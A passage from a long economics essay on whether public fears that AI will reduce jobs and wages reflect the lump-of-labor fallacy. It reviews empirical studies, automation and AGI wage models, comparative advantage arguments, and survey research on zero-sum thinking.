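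Early retirement is a cleaner test. From the 1970s, several European governments encouraged older workers to retire early, partly to free up jobs for the young. Jonathan Gruber and David Wise brought together research teams from twelve countries to see whether this had worked, and published the results in 2010. The teams found that young people were no more likely to have jobs when fewer older people did, and if anything employment in the two groups rose and fell together. Booms and recessions affect both groups at once, which could hide some competition between them, but the teams tried to allow for this and still found no trade-off.

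A single firm, however, has a limited payroll budget and a limited number of desks, so its number of jobs is close to fixed for a year or two. Boeri, Pietro Garibaldi and Espen Moen found that after Italy suddenly raised its pension age in 2011, the firms left with the most older workers hired fewer young ones.

Large arrivals of workers also test the premise that the number of jobs is fixed. In 1980 the Mariel boatlift brought about 125,000 Cubans to Florida, and Miami's labor force grew by 7% within months. If the number of jobs were fixed, unemployment should have risen by nearly as much. David Card compared Miami with similar cities and found almost no effect on the wages or unemployment of the workers already there. George Borjas later argued that wages did fall sharply for men who had not finished high school, and other economists replied that his sample was too small to trust. Even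 if Borjas is right, a drop in one group's wages is a much smaller effect than a fixed number of jobs would have produced.

A case from the German border is less reassuring. After 1990, Germany let Czechs commute to work in nearby German districts but not live there. Christian Dustmann, Uta Schönberg and Jan Stuhler found that employment of local Germans fell markedly, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. The Cubans in Miami rented apartments and bought groceries, which created work for others, whereas the Czech commuters could take much of their pay back across the border. AI is similar to the commuters because it doesn't spend money locally. The extra demand has to come from its owners and from customers who pay lower prices, and they may live far from the people it replaces.

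Together, these studies make it very hard to believe that the amount of work in a whole country stays fixed over several years. But they are consistent with it staying nearly fixed for a while in one firm or district, which is where most people see jobs come and go.

### Why people might find the mistake convincing

Boyer and Petersen argue that ignorance doesn't explain why this error is so common. People who know nothing about a subject should have vague or random opinions, as most people do about quantum mechanics, but popular beliefs about the economy are fairly specific and similar from person to person. Boyer and Petersen also find it unsatisfying to attribute these beliefs to a bias, since naming the bias often just restates the belief.

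They propose instead that people think about the economy with mental systems that evolved for exchange in small groups of foragers. Each system responds only to certain kinds of information. The ownership system, for example, responds to who had a thing first and how much effort somebody put into it. Even young children think that working on an object gives a person some claim to it. The system doesn't respond to whether anybody wants to buy the object, so effort seems to be the source of value and people overlook demand. Other systems track rival groups and newcomers who take a benefit without contributing to it, which makes it easy to believe that immigrants steal jobs.

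Boyer and Petersen include the idea of a fixed amount of work among popular beliefs about regulation, along with the hope that shorter hours will reduce unemployment. They trace such beliefs to the lack of an evolved mental system for working out how thousands of strangers will react to a change in prices, which two foragers trading meat for tools had no need to do. People need this kind of reasoning to see how a cheaper product saves customers money and how those savings can lead to a job in another town. They can learn it, as they learn physics, but it takes effort and usually schooling.

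The theory would explain the public's mistake, if it is one, but there is little evidence for this part of it. Boyer and Petersen concede that no study has tested their explanation of beliefs about regulation. Their critics doubt that the mistake needs an evolutionary explanation. Leiser and Shemesh (2018), in *Economic complexities and cognitive hurdles*, argue that many misconceptions arise because the economy is complicated and human thinking has limits. Don Ross, in *Folk-economics* (2018), suggests that people may have no settled belief about the whole economy until someone asks, and then generalize from their own dealings in markets. Ross's suggestion fits the evidence from Italy well, since a worker who has watched a hiring freeze knows that when one person stays, another may not get a job.

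*Do the folk actually hold folk-economic beliefs?* (Tappin, Ross and McKay, 2018) objects that the public may not hold one of the beliefs on the list. In its reading of the surveys, people on balance may think immigration helps the economy. Boyer and Petersen's reply to their critics, *What is seen and what is not seen in the economy* (2018), maintains that general limits on thinking do not easily explain why people notice some parts of the economy and miss others. Acerbi and Sacco, in *Folk-economic beliefs as "evidential fiction"*, accept most of the theory but think the beliefs survive as stories, and that economists would do better to tell a rival story than to list facts.

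### Make-work bias and the survey of 1996

Caplan offers a simpler explanation. He thinks people suffer from make-work bias, the tendency to judge an economy by the jobs it keeps rather than by what it produces, and he calls fear of machines the most primitive form of this bias. His evidence comes from the Washington Post/Kaiser Family Foundation/Harvard University *Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy* (1996), in which 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists answered many of the same questions.

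| Item | Answer | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| More use of technology in the workplace | Good for the economy | 70% | 97% |
| More use of technology in the workplace | Bad for the economy | 17% | 0% |
| Recent downsizing of large corporations | Good for the economy | 21% | 54% |
| Recent downsizing of large corporations | Bad for the economy | 59% | 16% |
| Technology is displacing workers | Major reason the economy is not doing better | 46% | 2% |
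| Companies are downsizing | Major reason the economy is not doing better | 59% | 5% |
| Companies are sending jobs overseas | Major reason the economy is not doing better | 68% | 6% |
| New technology, foreign competition and downsizing together | Good for the country in 20 years | 43% | 93% |

The gaps between economists and the public are very large, and on downsizing the two majorities hold opposite views. Caplan considers the economists' view common sense and attributes the public's to habit. He argues that a worker with little to do at one firm could be producing something at another, so the layoff hurts the worker but benefits the country.

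The public of 1996 was not especially afraid of technology, though. Seven in ten thought more of it was good for the economy. When people had to pick the most important business-related reason for the economy's troubles, only 6% chose technology displacing workers, while 31% chose jobs going overseas. Boyer and Petersen would expect foreign rivals to alarm people more than machines do. Nearly every economist would agree that technology both helps the economy and displaces workers, and the two claims are consistent. About a quarter of the economists in the survey accepted displacement as a minor reason for the economy's troubles.

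Questions with a right answer provide better evidence of error. The survey asked the public what percentage of Americans were unemployed and looking for work. The true figure was a little over 5%, but the average guess was 20.6%, and four in ten people guessed 20% or more. Asked about the number of full-time jobs over the previous five years, 46% said it had fallen and 29% said it had risen. American employers had added more than ten million jobs during the recovery then under way. Someone who believes that a fifth of the country is out of work will fear new machines, whatever they assume about how much work there is to do.

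Caplan also looked at who disagreed most with the economists. Income made no difference once he allowed for other traits, which counts against the view that economists merely speak for the rich. Each step up his seven-level scale of schooling, however, closed about 9% of the average gap with the economists. The most educated were still 77% as far from the economists as the average person was, and the least educated were 133% as far. The pattern may have changed for AI, since Pew's 2026 survey found that in many middle-income countries the better educated were more likely to expect job losses.

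All of this treats economists' answers as the standard of truth. A critic on Econlib asked why Caplan calls the gap between the public and economists a bias but has no name for the gap between himself and the average economist. The problem has grown since. In 1996 hardly any economists thought technology was hurting the economy much by displacing workers, but most of the Clark Center's panel are now uncertain about AI and unemployment. When economists move toward the public's view, the measured bias shrinks even if the public's beliefs stay the same.

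### Whether anyone believes in the lump

Walker has argued for more than two decades that economists make the charge without evidence, and notes that they rarely quote anyone who holds the belief. In a 1996 paper on German working hours, for example, Hunt wrote that the reasoning behind shorter weeks was "usually" based on a fallacy of this kind, but cited nobody. Economists also disagree about what is wrong with the reasoning. Hunt expected firms to replace workers with other inputs if shorter hours made labor less attractive, while Richard Layard and his co-authors expected shorter hours to push up inflation until the government let unemployment rise again. Three dictionaries of economics that Walker consulted define the fallacy the same way but give three different explanations of the mistake. Walker (2007) repeats the complaint about contradictory explanations in *Why economists dislike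 a lump of labor*.

His best historical point is that John Rae, who accused workers of believing in a fixed amount of work, made a version of the same error by assuming a fixed amount of money to pay for it. Sidney Webb and Harold Cox had argued that people newly in work would produce the goods that paid for their wages. Rae dismissed this because he thought wages had to come out of existing capital. Economists had by then largely abandoned that doctrine, known as the wages fund, and Rae himself had called it dead and buried in its original form.

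Walker offers other explanations for the behavior Schloss observed. In Angry Bear's *The Othering of "Economic Illiteracy"*, he cites Maurice Dobb, who thought that workers held back because they wanted more pay per unit of effort and bodily wear, and Robert Hoxie, who thought that unions reasoned from conditions in their local economy and had no theory of the economy as a whole. Angry Bear's *As Common as Ditchwater* traces "lump o' labour" to working-class slang for a quantity of effort that deserved a proportionate reward. If Walker is right, Schloss turned a remark about fair pay into a theory of employment.

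People can also favor shorter hours without assuming a fixed amount of work. In 1909 the economist Sydney Chapman argued that tired workers produce less per hour, so a shorter day can lower the cost of each item and increase sales, just as a machine would. Walker illustrates this with estimates that Edward Denison published in 1962. Cutting a 42-hour week by 10% would raise hourly output by 4.9%, and employers would need 5.9% more full-time workers to produce as much as before, not the 11% that simple division gives. The estimates are old, and the 5.9% figure assumes that output stays the same, which is close to the assumption Walker says supporters of shorter hours don't need. But he expects lower costs to increase output, which is the same reasoning economists use to defend machines.

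Walker shows that the charge that people believe in a fixed quantity of jobs rests on poor evidence. Even Boyer and Petersen, who list this as a popular belief, cite no survey for it, only two books written to expose economic fallacies. Walker doesn't show that the charge is false, though, and some people surely do think this way.

### What a "fewer jobs" answer leaves open

The polls on AI have the same weakness. In Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026), respondents could agree or disagree that AI would cause widespread job losses within ten years. Only 11% disagreed. But a person can expect job losses without assuming that the amount of work is fixed, because the number of jobs depends on two things:

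work for people = total work × share of it that people do

Suppose people now do all of an economy's 100 units of work. One person believes the amount of work is fixed and expects AI to take 40 units, leaving 60 for people. Another expects the economy to grow to 150 units and AI to do 60% of all work, old and new, which also leaves 60 for people. Both will tell a pollster that there will be fewer jobs, but only the first has made the mistake that Schloss described. Pointing to lower prices and new industries doesn't answer the second person, who has already counted them. With AI doing 60% of the work, the total would have to grow to 250 units before people had as much to do as they started with.

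The farming example is of limited use here because tractors could not do the factory jobs that farm workers moved into, while AI might be able to do the new jobs as well. The task models of automation that economists now use allow for this possibility. The Americans who expect AI to speed up growth without adding jobs may be reasoning in a similar way.

Economists reply that people can keep jobs even if AI is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour of computing time AI can write 10 contracts or answer 20 customer questions, and that in an hour a person can write 1 contract or answer 10 questions. In the time it takes to answer 10 questions, AI could write 5 contracts, but the person could write only 1. More work gets done if the person answers the questions and AI writes contracts. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which Caplan uses to defend trade and immigration. It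 holds as long as computing time is scarce, but it doesn't guarantee the person any minimum pay.

A few extra questions would separate the two kinds of respondent.

| Question | Assumes a fixed amount of work | Expects AI to do the new work |
|---|---|---|
| If a million working-age people moved here, would there be more jobs in ten years? | No | Yes |
| If older workers retired earlier, would more young people have jobs? | Yes | Not in the long run |
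| Counting people and machines together, will there be more work to do in 20 years? | No | Yes |
| If AI never learned to do more than it can today, would it still leave fewer jobs in 20 years? | Yes | Probably not |

In a 2009 Eurobarometer survey, pollsters asked something like the question about retirement, and more than half of Europeans agreed that when older people work longer, fewer jobs are left for the young. This is the closest we have to direct evidence that the belief is common. It contradicts what Gruber and Wise found for whole countries, although some of those who agreed may have been thinking of their own workplace. Pew, YouGov, CivicScience and Verasight asked people what they expected from AI, but not why. A pollster would need to ask the same people both sets of questions. If most of those who expect AI to reduce jobs also deny that newcomers add any, the economists' diagnosis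 is probably right. If they say that there will be plenty of new work but machines will do it, they disagree with the economists about what AI will be able to do, and explaining the lump of labor fallacy will not change their minds.

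## The case that standard models leave out what workers fear

Economists have built models in which machines make workers as a group poorer, without assuming a fixed amount of work. The earlier arithmetic about cheaper products treated labor as the only cost, so every dollar that customers saved and spent elsewhere became wages. When some of that spending goes to the owners of machines, workers can receive less than before even if customers spend everything they saved.

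### When machines take over tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks that firms assign to workers or machines. In the displacement effect, machines take over tasks that people did, and demand for labor falls. In the productivity effect, automation makes production cheaper, so firms sell more and need more people for the tasks machines can't do. In the reinstatement effect, new tasks appear that people do better than machines, and demand for labor rises.

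In a simple version, every task takes an equal share of spending and machines do a share *a* of the tasks. With output Y and L workers:

labor share = 1 − a

wage = (1 − a) × Y ÷ L

Suppose *a* rises from 0.40 to 0.46. The labor share falls from 0.60 to 0.54, a 10% cut, so wages rise only if output grows by more than about 11% (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). If output grows by 5%, wages fall by 5.5% (0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945), leaving workers worse off even though the country is richer and nobody is unemployed.

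The growth in output depends on how much the machines save:

growth in output ≈ newly automated share of tasks × ln(cost of a worker ÷ cost of a machine)

A machine that saves firms little can be worse for wages than one that saves them a lot. Suppose a machine can at first do the next task for two thirds of what a worker costs, and firms have a fixed stock of machines to spread over the extra tasks. As machines get scarcer, their cost rises to about 85% of a worker's. Output grows by only 1.7%, and wages fall by 8.5%. Acemoglu and Restrepo have called such technology "so-so" because it displaces many workers and saves little. One example is an automated phone menu that costs slightly less than a receptionist. At the starting point, automating one more task raises wages only if the machine does it for less than about 19% of a worker's cost.

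The fall in wages need not last. The return on machines has risen, so investors buy more of them until the return falls back to its old level. By then the stock of machines is about a third larger than at the start, output is 16% higher, and wages are 4.6% higher, although the labor share is still 54%. This adjustment takes about ten years if the stock of machines grows by 3% a year. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), in *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation*, similarly find that the productivity effect dominates in the long run because capital adjusts. But automation lowers the pay of the particular workers it replaces, so it widens wage inequality when it replaces low-skill workers and narrows it when it replaces high-skill ones.

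Most rich countries may have enough capital to avoid a fall in wages. *Resolving the Automation Paradox* shows that wages are highest at a particular labor share, which depends only on capital per worker. It estimates that the labor share is above that point in all twelve industrialized countries studied, so further automation should raise wages. The proof assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. The result is a serious objection to inferring lower pay from a falling labor share.

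New tasks can also protect workers. If they bring the machines' share back down to 0.42, 5% growth raises wages by 1.5% instead of lowering them by 5.5%. In the task model, new tasks always raise both the labor share and the demand for labor, but nothing ensures that they arrive fast enough. Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded from American industry data that employment had grown more slowly over three decades because displacement had sped up while reinstatement and productivity growth had weakened. They inferred these effects from changes in the division of income rather than by counting new tasks, so the evidence for weaker reinstatement is indirect.

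### When AI can do almost any task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that new tasks offer workers lasting protection. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task people can do. The paper breaks work down into pieces much smaller than the tasks in a job description. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, is a new job made up of old pieces, such as deciding what one wants, reading a draft and judging whether to try again. If machines can do the pieces, they can do the next new job as soon as somebody invents it.

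Korinek and Suh rank these pieces by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing power grows, machines can do more of the list. The pieces also depend on one another, so doing more of one hardly makes up for a shortage of another. While some of them still require people and there is plenty of capital, human labor is scarce and pays well. That scarcity ends when the automated share of tasks reaches

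(K ÷ L) ÷ (1 + K ÷ L)

where K ÷ L is capital per worker, in units that each do as much as one worker. With ten units per worker, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Beyond it, some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and they earn only what a machine earns.

In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, with ten units of capital per worker, wages rise until machines do about 80% of the tasks, then drop by about 85% even as output keeps growing. If the economy resembled this illustration, we would expect wages to rise before the drop, so two centuries of rising wages don't rule it out.

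Investment raises the threshold, so the outcome depends on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, faster automation speeds up wage growth as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 9% a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, wages fall to the return on a machine and stay there. These cutoffs assume that capital in a fully automated economy earns 50% a year before wear and tear. A lower return would lower both cutoffs.

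| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, with some always left | Grow by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail stays out of reach | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

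These are simulations, and Korinek and Suh don't say how likely each one is. They also find that two things the simulations leave out could change the results. If minerals or other resources in fixed supply earn a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and after about 25 years they have fallen to the machine's level. But if AI also speeds up research, everything becomes more productive, including people, and wages can start growing again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter but didn't model them together.

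How far wages fall also depends on the assumption that one unit of capital matches one worker at every task machines can do. But some human work might take an enormous amount of computing to copy.

### When the cost of computing caps wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, allows for these differences. Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, assumes that enough computing power can eventually do any job and that its supply keeps growing without limit. Physical work counts too, with the energy for it included in the cost. Once AI does all the work that growth depends on, nobody will pay a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work:

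highest possible wage = computing needed for an hour of the person's work × value of a unit of computing in its other uses

Suppose machines need 40 units of computing to do an hour of a plumber's work, and each unit could produce $2 of something else. The plumber can then earn at most $80 an hour. If better software and robots reduce the computing needed to 4 units, the cap falls to $8. If it stays at 40 units but new technology raises the value of each unit to $3, the cap rises to $120.

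Restrepo divides work into bottlenecks, which are essential to growth, and supplementary work, which is not. Producing energy and delivering goods are probably bottlenecks, while the arts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary. The economy eventually automates every bottleneck, but people may keep some supplementary work forever because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated. Restrepo makes a weaker claim, calling it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work never will be. The result is also worse for workers than Fortune's summary suggests, because people keep this work only if they earn less than it would cost to automate it.

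The labor share falls toward zero because computing power grows and the number of people doesn't. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10^18 operations a second, which comes to about 10^28 for eight billion people. All the world's computers can do about 10^21, but one speculative estimate for the distant future is 10^54. People would then supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of total computing power.

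Pay can rise even as labor's share of income falls. When Restrepo's model includes AI that does scientific research, better technology keeps raising the value of computing. Wages in the model also grow, even though nearly all income goes to the owners of computers.

Restrepo also argues that AGI can't push total wages below what workers earned before it. If it did, some workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce as much as they used to. They would add more to output in the zone than outside it, which can't happen in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently.

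The argument is sound under its assumptions, but it starts from an economy with no automation by computers. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would also gain starting from today's partly automated economy. The starting point matters in Korinek and Suh's model, where the wage is the same when machines do nothing as when they do everything, and higher in between. Full automation therefore leaves workers no worse off than no automation, but it could leave them much worse off than they are now. The zone would also need land and energy. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if people in the zone have to compete with AI for such resources, though he expects AI to help expand the supply.

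The total can also rise while particular workers lose. If a shortage of computing holds automation back, Restrepo expects people to move gradually out of the tasks that machines take over. If computing is plentiful but good software is scarce, each breakthrough can suddenly cut the pay of the people it affects. When software overtakes a group of workers at the last task they did better, their wage always drops, because they have no such task left to move to.

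### What comparative advantage guarantees

The usual reply is that people will have a comparative advantage in something, however good AI gets. In the earlier example, where the person answered customers' questions while AI wrote contracts, the person's pay has an upper and a lower limit. Nobody will pay more for an hour of the person's time than the price of half an hour of computing, which would produce the same 10 answers. The person won't accept less than the price of a tenth of an hour of computing, because they could earn that much by spending the hour writing one contract, which AI can write in a tenth of an hour.

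If an hour of computing rents for $60, the person earns between $6 and $30 an hour. If it rents for $2, the person earns between 20 cents and $1. The person's comparative advantage is equally strong in both cases, but it doesn't determine whether they earn enough to live on. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a reply to an optimistic essay, points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks at a fraction of today's wages.

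The best-known defense of the optimistic view doesn't deny this. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Smith (2024) imagines that the same amount of computing could produce either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. It still makes sense to use the computing for engineering and let the doctor see the patient, even though AI is five times better at it. Smith argues that such jobs might pay very well in a society that AI had made rich, but says this isn't guaranteed.

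The comparative advantage argument depends on something that limits AI without also limiting people. Smith proposed computing power, because people don't need any to work. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he added a warning that data centers might take too much of the land and energy that people need, and suggested legal limits on them. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they still lost their work once the land for their stables and the time spent caring for them had more profitable uses.

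Smith and Restrepo disagree about whether the value of computing keeps rising as computing becomes abundant. Smith argued that its value in other uses rises without limit, because a richer society finds more to do with it. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of this kind of argument. But in Restrepo's basic model, where computing grows and technology otherwise does not change, the value of a unit of computing settles at a constant. It keeps rising only if new technology makes computing more productive. Ever-growing demand for AI is therefore not enough to keep wages rising.

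Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, expects land and energy to determine wages in the long run. Suppose land accounts for a tenth of the value of output, and AI and machines multiply the amounts of labor and capital a thousandfold while land stays fixed. Each unit of labor then adds only half as much to output, so wages halve unless better technology doubles productivity. Barnett thinks innovation could outpace this effect for many years, but not forever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which hardly seems physically possible.

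When people were the only workers, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers would starve and labor would become scarce again. This floor on wages disappears if AI can do the same work on less energy than a human body needs. Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and about two in three within 100 years. These odds do not come from the model. They also cover only wages, and people might live well on dividends or government payments while their work earned less than the cost of their food.

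### What could keep wages high

Computing may stay scarce for longer than Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues note that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year around the turn of the century, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. They also cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades at tasks computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But some of their evidence is out of date. They cited a best AI score of 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, and later systems have scored far higher.

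Some buyers want a person to do the work and don't care only about the result. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch, suggests that the "relational sector" may remain scarce. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, because fans pay to watch human struggle, which a machine can't supply. Korinek and Suh describe "nostalgic jobs," such as priest or judge, which a society might reserve for people even if machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages keep growing under full automation.

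The simple wage formula shows how much of this demand workers would need. If output grows tenfold and workers now receive 60% of it, their average pay rises as long as more than 6% of future income goes to human work. That seems achievable, and it fits the economists' forecast that care and service jobs will grow if AI progress is rapid. But the required share falls only while output grows. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, though far fewer than before the car.

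Restrepo expects many buyers who now insist on a person to switch to AI. A patient may prefer a human therapist to an equally good machine, but perhaps not to one that is always available, never tires and draws on the methods of the world's best therapists. Korinek and Suh likewise expect pressure to replace human judges if machines turn out to be much fairer. In such cases, the preference for people would only delay automation.

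Finally, people may keep doing a few tasks that limit how fast everything else can get done. If AI designs a thousand bridges a day but only an engineer can approve them, the engineer's time becomes extremely valuable. This is why wages rise at first in Korinek and Suh's model, and why they can rise forever if AI can never do some essential tasks. But high pay makes these tasks the most profitable ones to automate. Restrepo expects workers at bottlenecks to earn large premiums for a time and to lose them once AI can do the work. Workers who can't do the remaining tasks never get the premium. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where skills differ, an ever smaller group of workers earns ever higher wages, while everyone else earns only what it would cost to have a machine do their work.

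### Which fears the models support

| Model and main assumption | Lower wages | Lower labor share | Fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo, before investors add more machines | Yes, if the machines save little | Yes, unless new tasks make up for it | No |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo, after capital adjusts | No, apart from some groups of workers | Yes, unless new tasks make up for it | No |
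| Korinek and Suh, slow automation with some tasks always left | No, unless fixed resources hold back growth | Slightly | No |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | Yes, compared with the peak | Yes | No |
| Restrepo, full automation and ever more computing | Not in total compared with a world without AI, but possibly compared with today | Yes, toward zero | No |
| Barnett, full automation with fixed land and energy | Yes, in the long run | Yes, as AI does more of the labor | No, but wages may be too low to live on |
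| Smith, a limit on AI that doesn't bind people | No | Possible | No |

The last column follows from the models' assumption that people accept whatever wage the market offers. A collapse in demand for labor therefore shows up entirely as lower pay. For a model to show fewer jobs, an economist has to add something, such as time spent looking for work, a minimum wage, or people who stop working because the pay isn't worth it. If every 1% drop in wages led a quarter of a percent of workers to quit, the 5.5% drop in the first example would reduce employment by about 1.4%. A minimum wage can have a larger effect. In the models, a support agent whose work a computer can do for $5 an hour keeps working for $5, but where the legal minimum is $10, that agent has no job.

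## The case that the dispute is about who gains

In most models of advanced AI, output keeps growing while labor's share of income falls, so a person could accept an economist's forecast and still object to the outcome. Many Americans seem to hold roughly this view, since on balance they expect AI to speed up growth but not to add jobs. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told The Atlantic in *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) that many Americans are "not convinced they're going to be the winners," and that they base this on the last 20 years of technology.

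If the public's mood reflects concern about who gains, correcting people's beliefs about the number of jobs would not address that concern. Suppose an economist convinces a laid-off support agent that the savings from the new software will eventually pay for as many jobs as it removed. The agent can reply, without committing the lump-of-labor fallacy, that those jobs will be in another city, that they will pay less, and that shareholders will keep the rest. Concern about who gains would also help explain why the public and the economists in Karger and colleagues' study made similar forecasts but differed by 43 points on a job guarantee.

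A person can expect to miss out on a gain without thinking that other people's gain will make them poorer. Much of the research concerns zero-sum thinking, the stronger belief that some people gain because others lose.

### How economists measured zero-sum thinking

Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, surveyed about 20,400 US residents online between October 2020 and July 2023. Respondents said how strongly they agreed or disagreed with four statements:

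- If one ethnic group becomes richer, other groups generally pay for it.
- If people without American citizenship do better economically, citizens generally do worse.
- If one country makes more money from trade, the other makes less.
- If one income class becomes wealthier, other classes usually lose.

People agreed most readily with the statement about income classes. Those who agreed with one statement also tended to agree with the others (correlations between 0.29 and 0.57), even though the statements about citizenship and income appeal to different political camps. Chinoy and colleagues took this as a sign of a general outlook and combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, on which the average score was about 0.51.

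People with higher scores were more likely to support redistribution from rich to poor, universal health care, and affirmative action for women and Black Americans. They were also more likely to want limits on immigration. These links remained after Chinoy and colleagues controlled for income, education, party, trust in other people, and beliefs about whether success depends on luck or effort.

Part of this link is circular, because somebody who says the rich gain at others' expense has nearly made the case for taxing them. Chinoy and colleagues therefore recalculated the index for each policy, leaving out the statement closest to it. The links were about half as strong but still clear. People's views on trade and immigrants, for example, help predict their views on taxing the rich.

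The link between seeing the economy as zero-sum and supporting redistribution is stronger among the rich, which counts against the idea that poorer people call the economy zero-sum because they would profit from redistribution. Going from the bottom of the zero-sum index to the top raises predicted support for redistribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.13 in households with incomes under $25,000 and by 0.20 in those above $100,000. Chinoy and colleagues suggest that people want to correct a harm they think one group has done to another, or object to how the money was made. If people think about AI in the same way, giving them shares in AI companies would not necessarily win them over.

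### Why it cuts across the parties

Democrats score somewhat higher than Republicans on zero-sum thinking on average, but the two groups overlap heavily. Democrats are more zero-sum about ethnic groups, trade and income, while Republicans are more zero-sum about citizenship. Zero-sum thinking goes with support for both higher taxes on the rich, which Democrats favor, and tighter immigration rules, which Republicans favor.

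Zero-sum thinking therefore helps explain differences within each party. The most zero-sum Democrats worry more about immigration than other Democrats do, and the most zero-sum Republicans are more supportive of redistribution than other Republicans are. Democrats in the top quarter of the index were also unusually likely to report voting for Donald Trump in 2016. Chinoy and colleagues think his rhetoric may have attracted them because it often set one group against another, such as immigrants against the native-born or China against the United States. Among Republicans, the index did not predict voting for him.

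### Family history

Chinoy and colleagues also asked respondents about their parents and grandparents, to see whether zero-sum thinking reflects a family's experience. Respondents rated their household's income on a five-step scale, from far below average to far above it, and did the same for the homes in which they, their father and their paternal grandfather grew up. Each step a family had climbed between the parents' generation and the respondent's was associated with a zero-sum score 0.022 lower, about a tenth of the usual spread between people. Climbs in earlier generations were associated with differences of about the same size.

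However, if losing ground taught people to see the economy as zero-sum, those who moved down the income scale should have had higher scores, and there was no clear link. It would therefore be hasty to assume that people who lose good jobs to AI will start to think this way, though relative income is only a rough measure of what people went through.

Immigrants averaged 0.47 on the index, compared with 0.52 for people whose families had been in the country for more than three generations. People whose grandparents grew up in counties with many immigrants between 1860 and 1920 also scored lower, even if their own families had not immigrated. Chinoy and colleagues suggest that residents of those counties saw the newcomers prosper without making their neighbors poorer.

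Slavery is zero-sum because the enslaver takes what the enslaved person produces. Black respondents had the highest average score for zero-sum thinking of any racial group, and those who reported an enslaved ancestor scored 0.02 higher than other Black respondents. But 44% of Black respondents did not know whether they had an enslaved ancestor, so the comparison is imprecise. People who grew up in counties where slavery was common in 1860 also scored higher.

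About 6% of White respondents reported an enslaved ancestor, which could include indentured servants and prisoners in concentration camps. They scored 0.14 higher than other White respondents, a gap seven times as large as the one among Black respondents. Chinoy and colleagues suggest that racism after slavery affected all Black Americans, whatever their ancestry, which would narrow the gap among them. Another possibility is that respondents decided for themselves what counted as enslavement, and those with a zero-sum outlook were quicker to describe a family's hardship that way.

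Younger Americans score higher on zero-sum thinking than older ones. Older Americans grew up while the incomes of the poorer half of the country were rising quickly, and younger ones mostly did not. To separate the effect of upbringing from that of age, Chinoy and colleagues used the World Values Survey, which has asked respondents in 72 countries whether people can only get rich at others' expense. Those who grew up during faster growth were less likely to think so, but the effect is small. One extra percentage point of growth a year throughout a person's first 20 years lowers the expected answer by about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if AI greatly speeds up growth, this pattern gives little reason to expect faster growth to change many minds quickly.

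### Whether the belief causes the policy view

Survey correlations like these can't show whether zero-sum thinking makes people want redistribution or whether something else, such as a hard life, leads to both. *Zero-Sum Views and Support for Redistribution Across Borders* (Balietti and Marino-Fages, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 2,116 British adults.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, wrote about a time in their education or career when one person could succeed only if another lost out. The other half wrote about a time when several people could succeed without harming one another. Both halves then imagined themselves as a neighborhood leader, a technology executive and a trade official, and chose among actions that fitted the view they had written about. The exercise shifted beliefs, with the zero-sum half scoring 0.25 standard deviations higher than the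 other half on an index of zero-sum beliefs. Participants could then give some of a £1 bonus to a charity that fights poverty abroad, and they answered questions about global redistribution, globalization and migration.

As in the United States, British participants with stronger zero-sum beliefs were also more supportive of redistribution, in this case between countries. If the beliefs caused that support, the exercise that strengthened them should have increased it. The exercise's estimated effects on stated policy views were mostly negative and too small to distinguish from zero. It reduced the share of people who gave anything to charity by 6.9 percentage points, from 83%, but hardly changed the average gift. It did not seem to reduce giving among participants who learned where their household ranked in the world's income distribution, which was usually higher than they had guessed.

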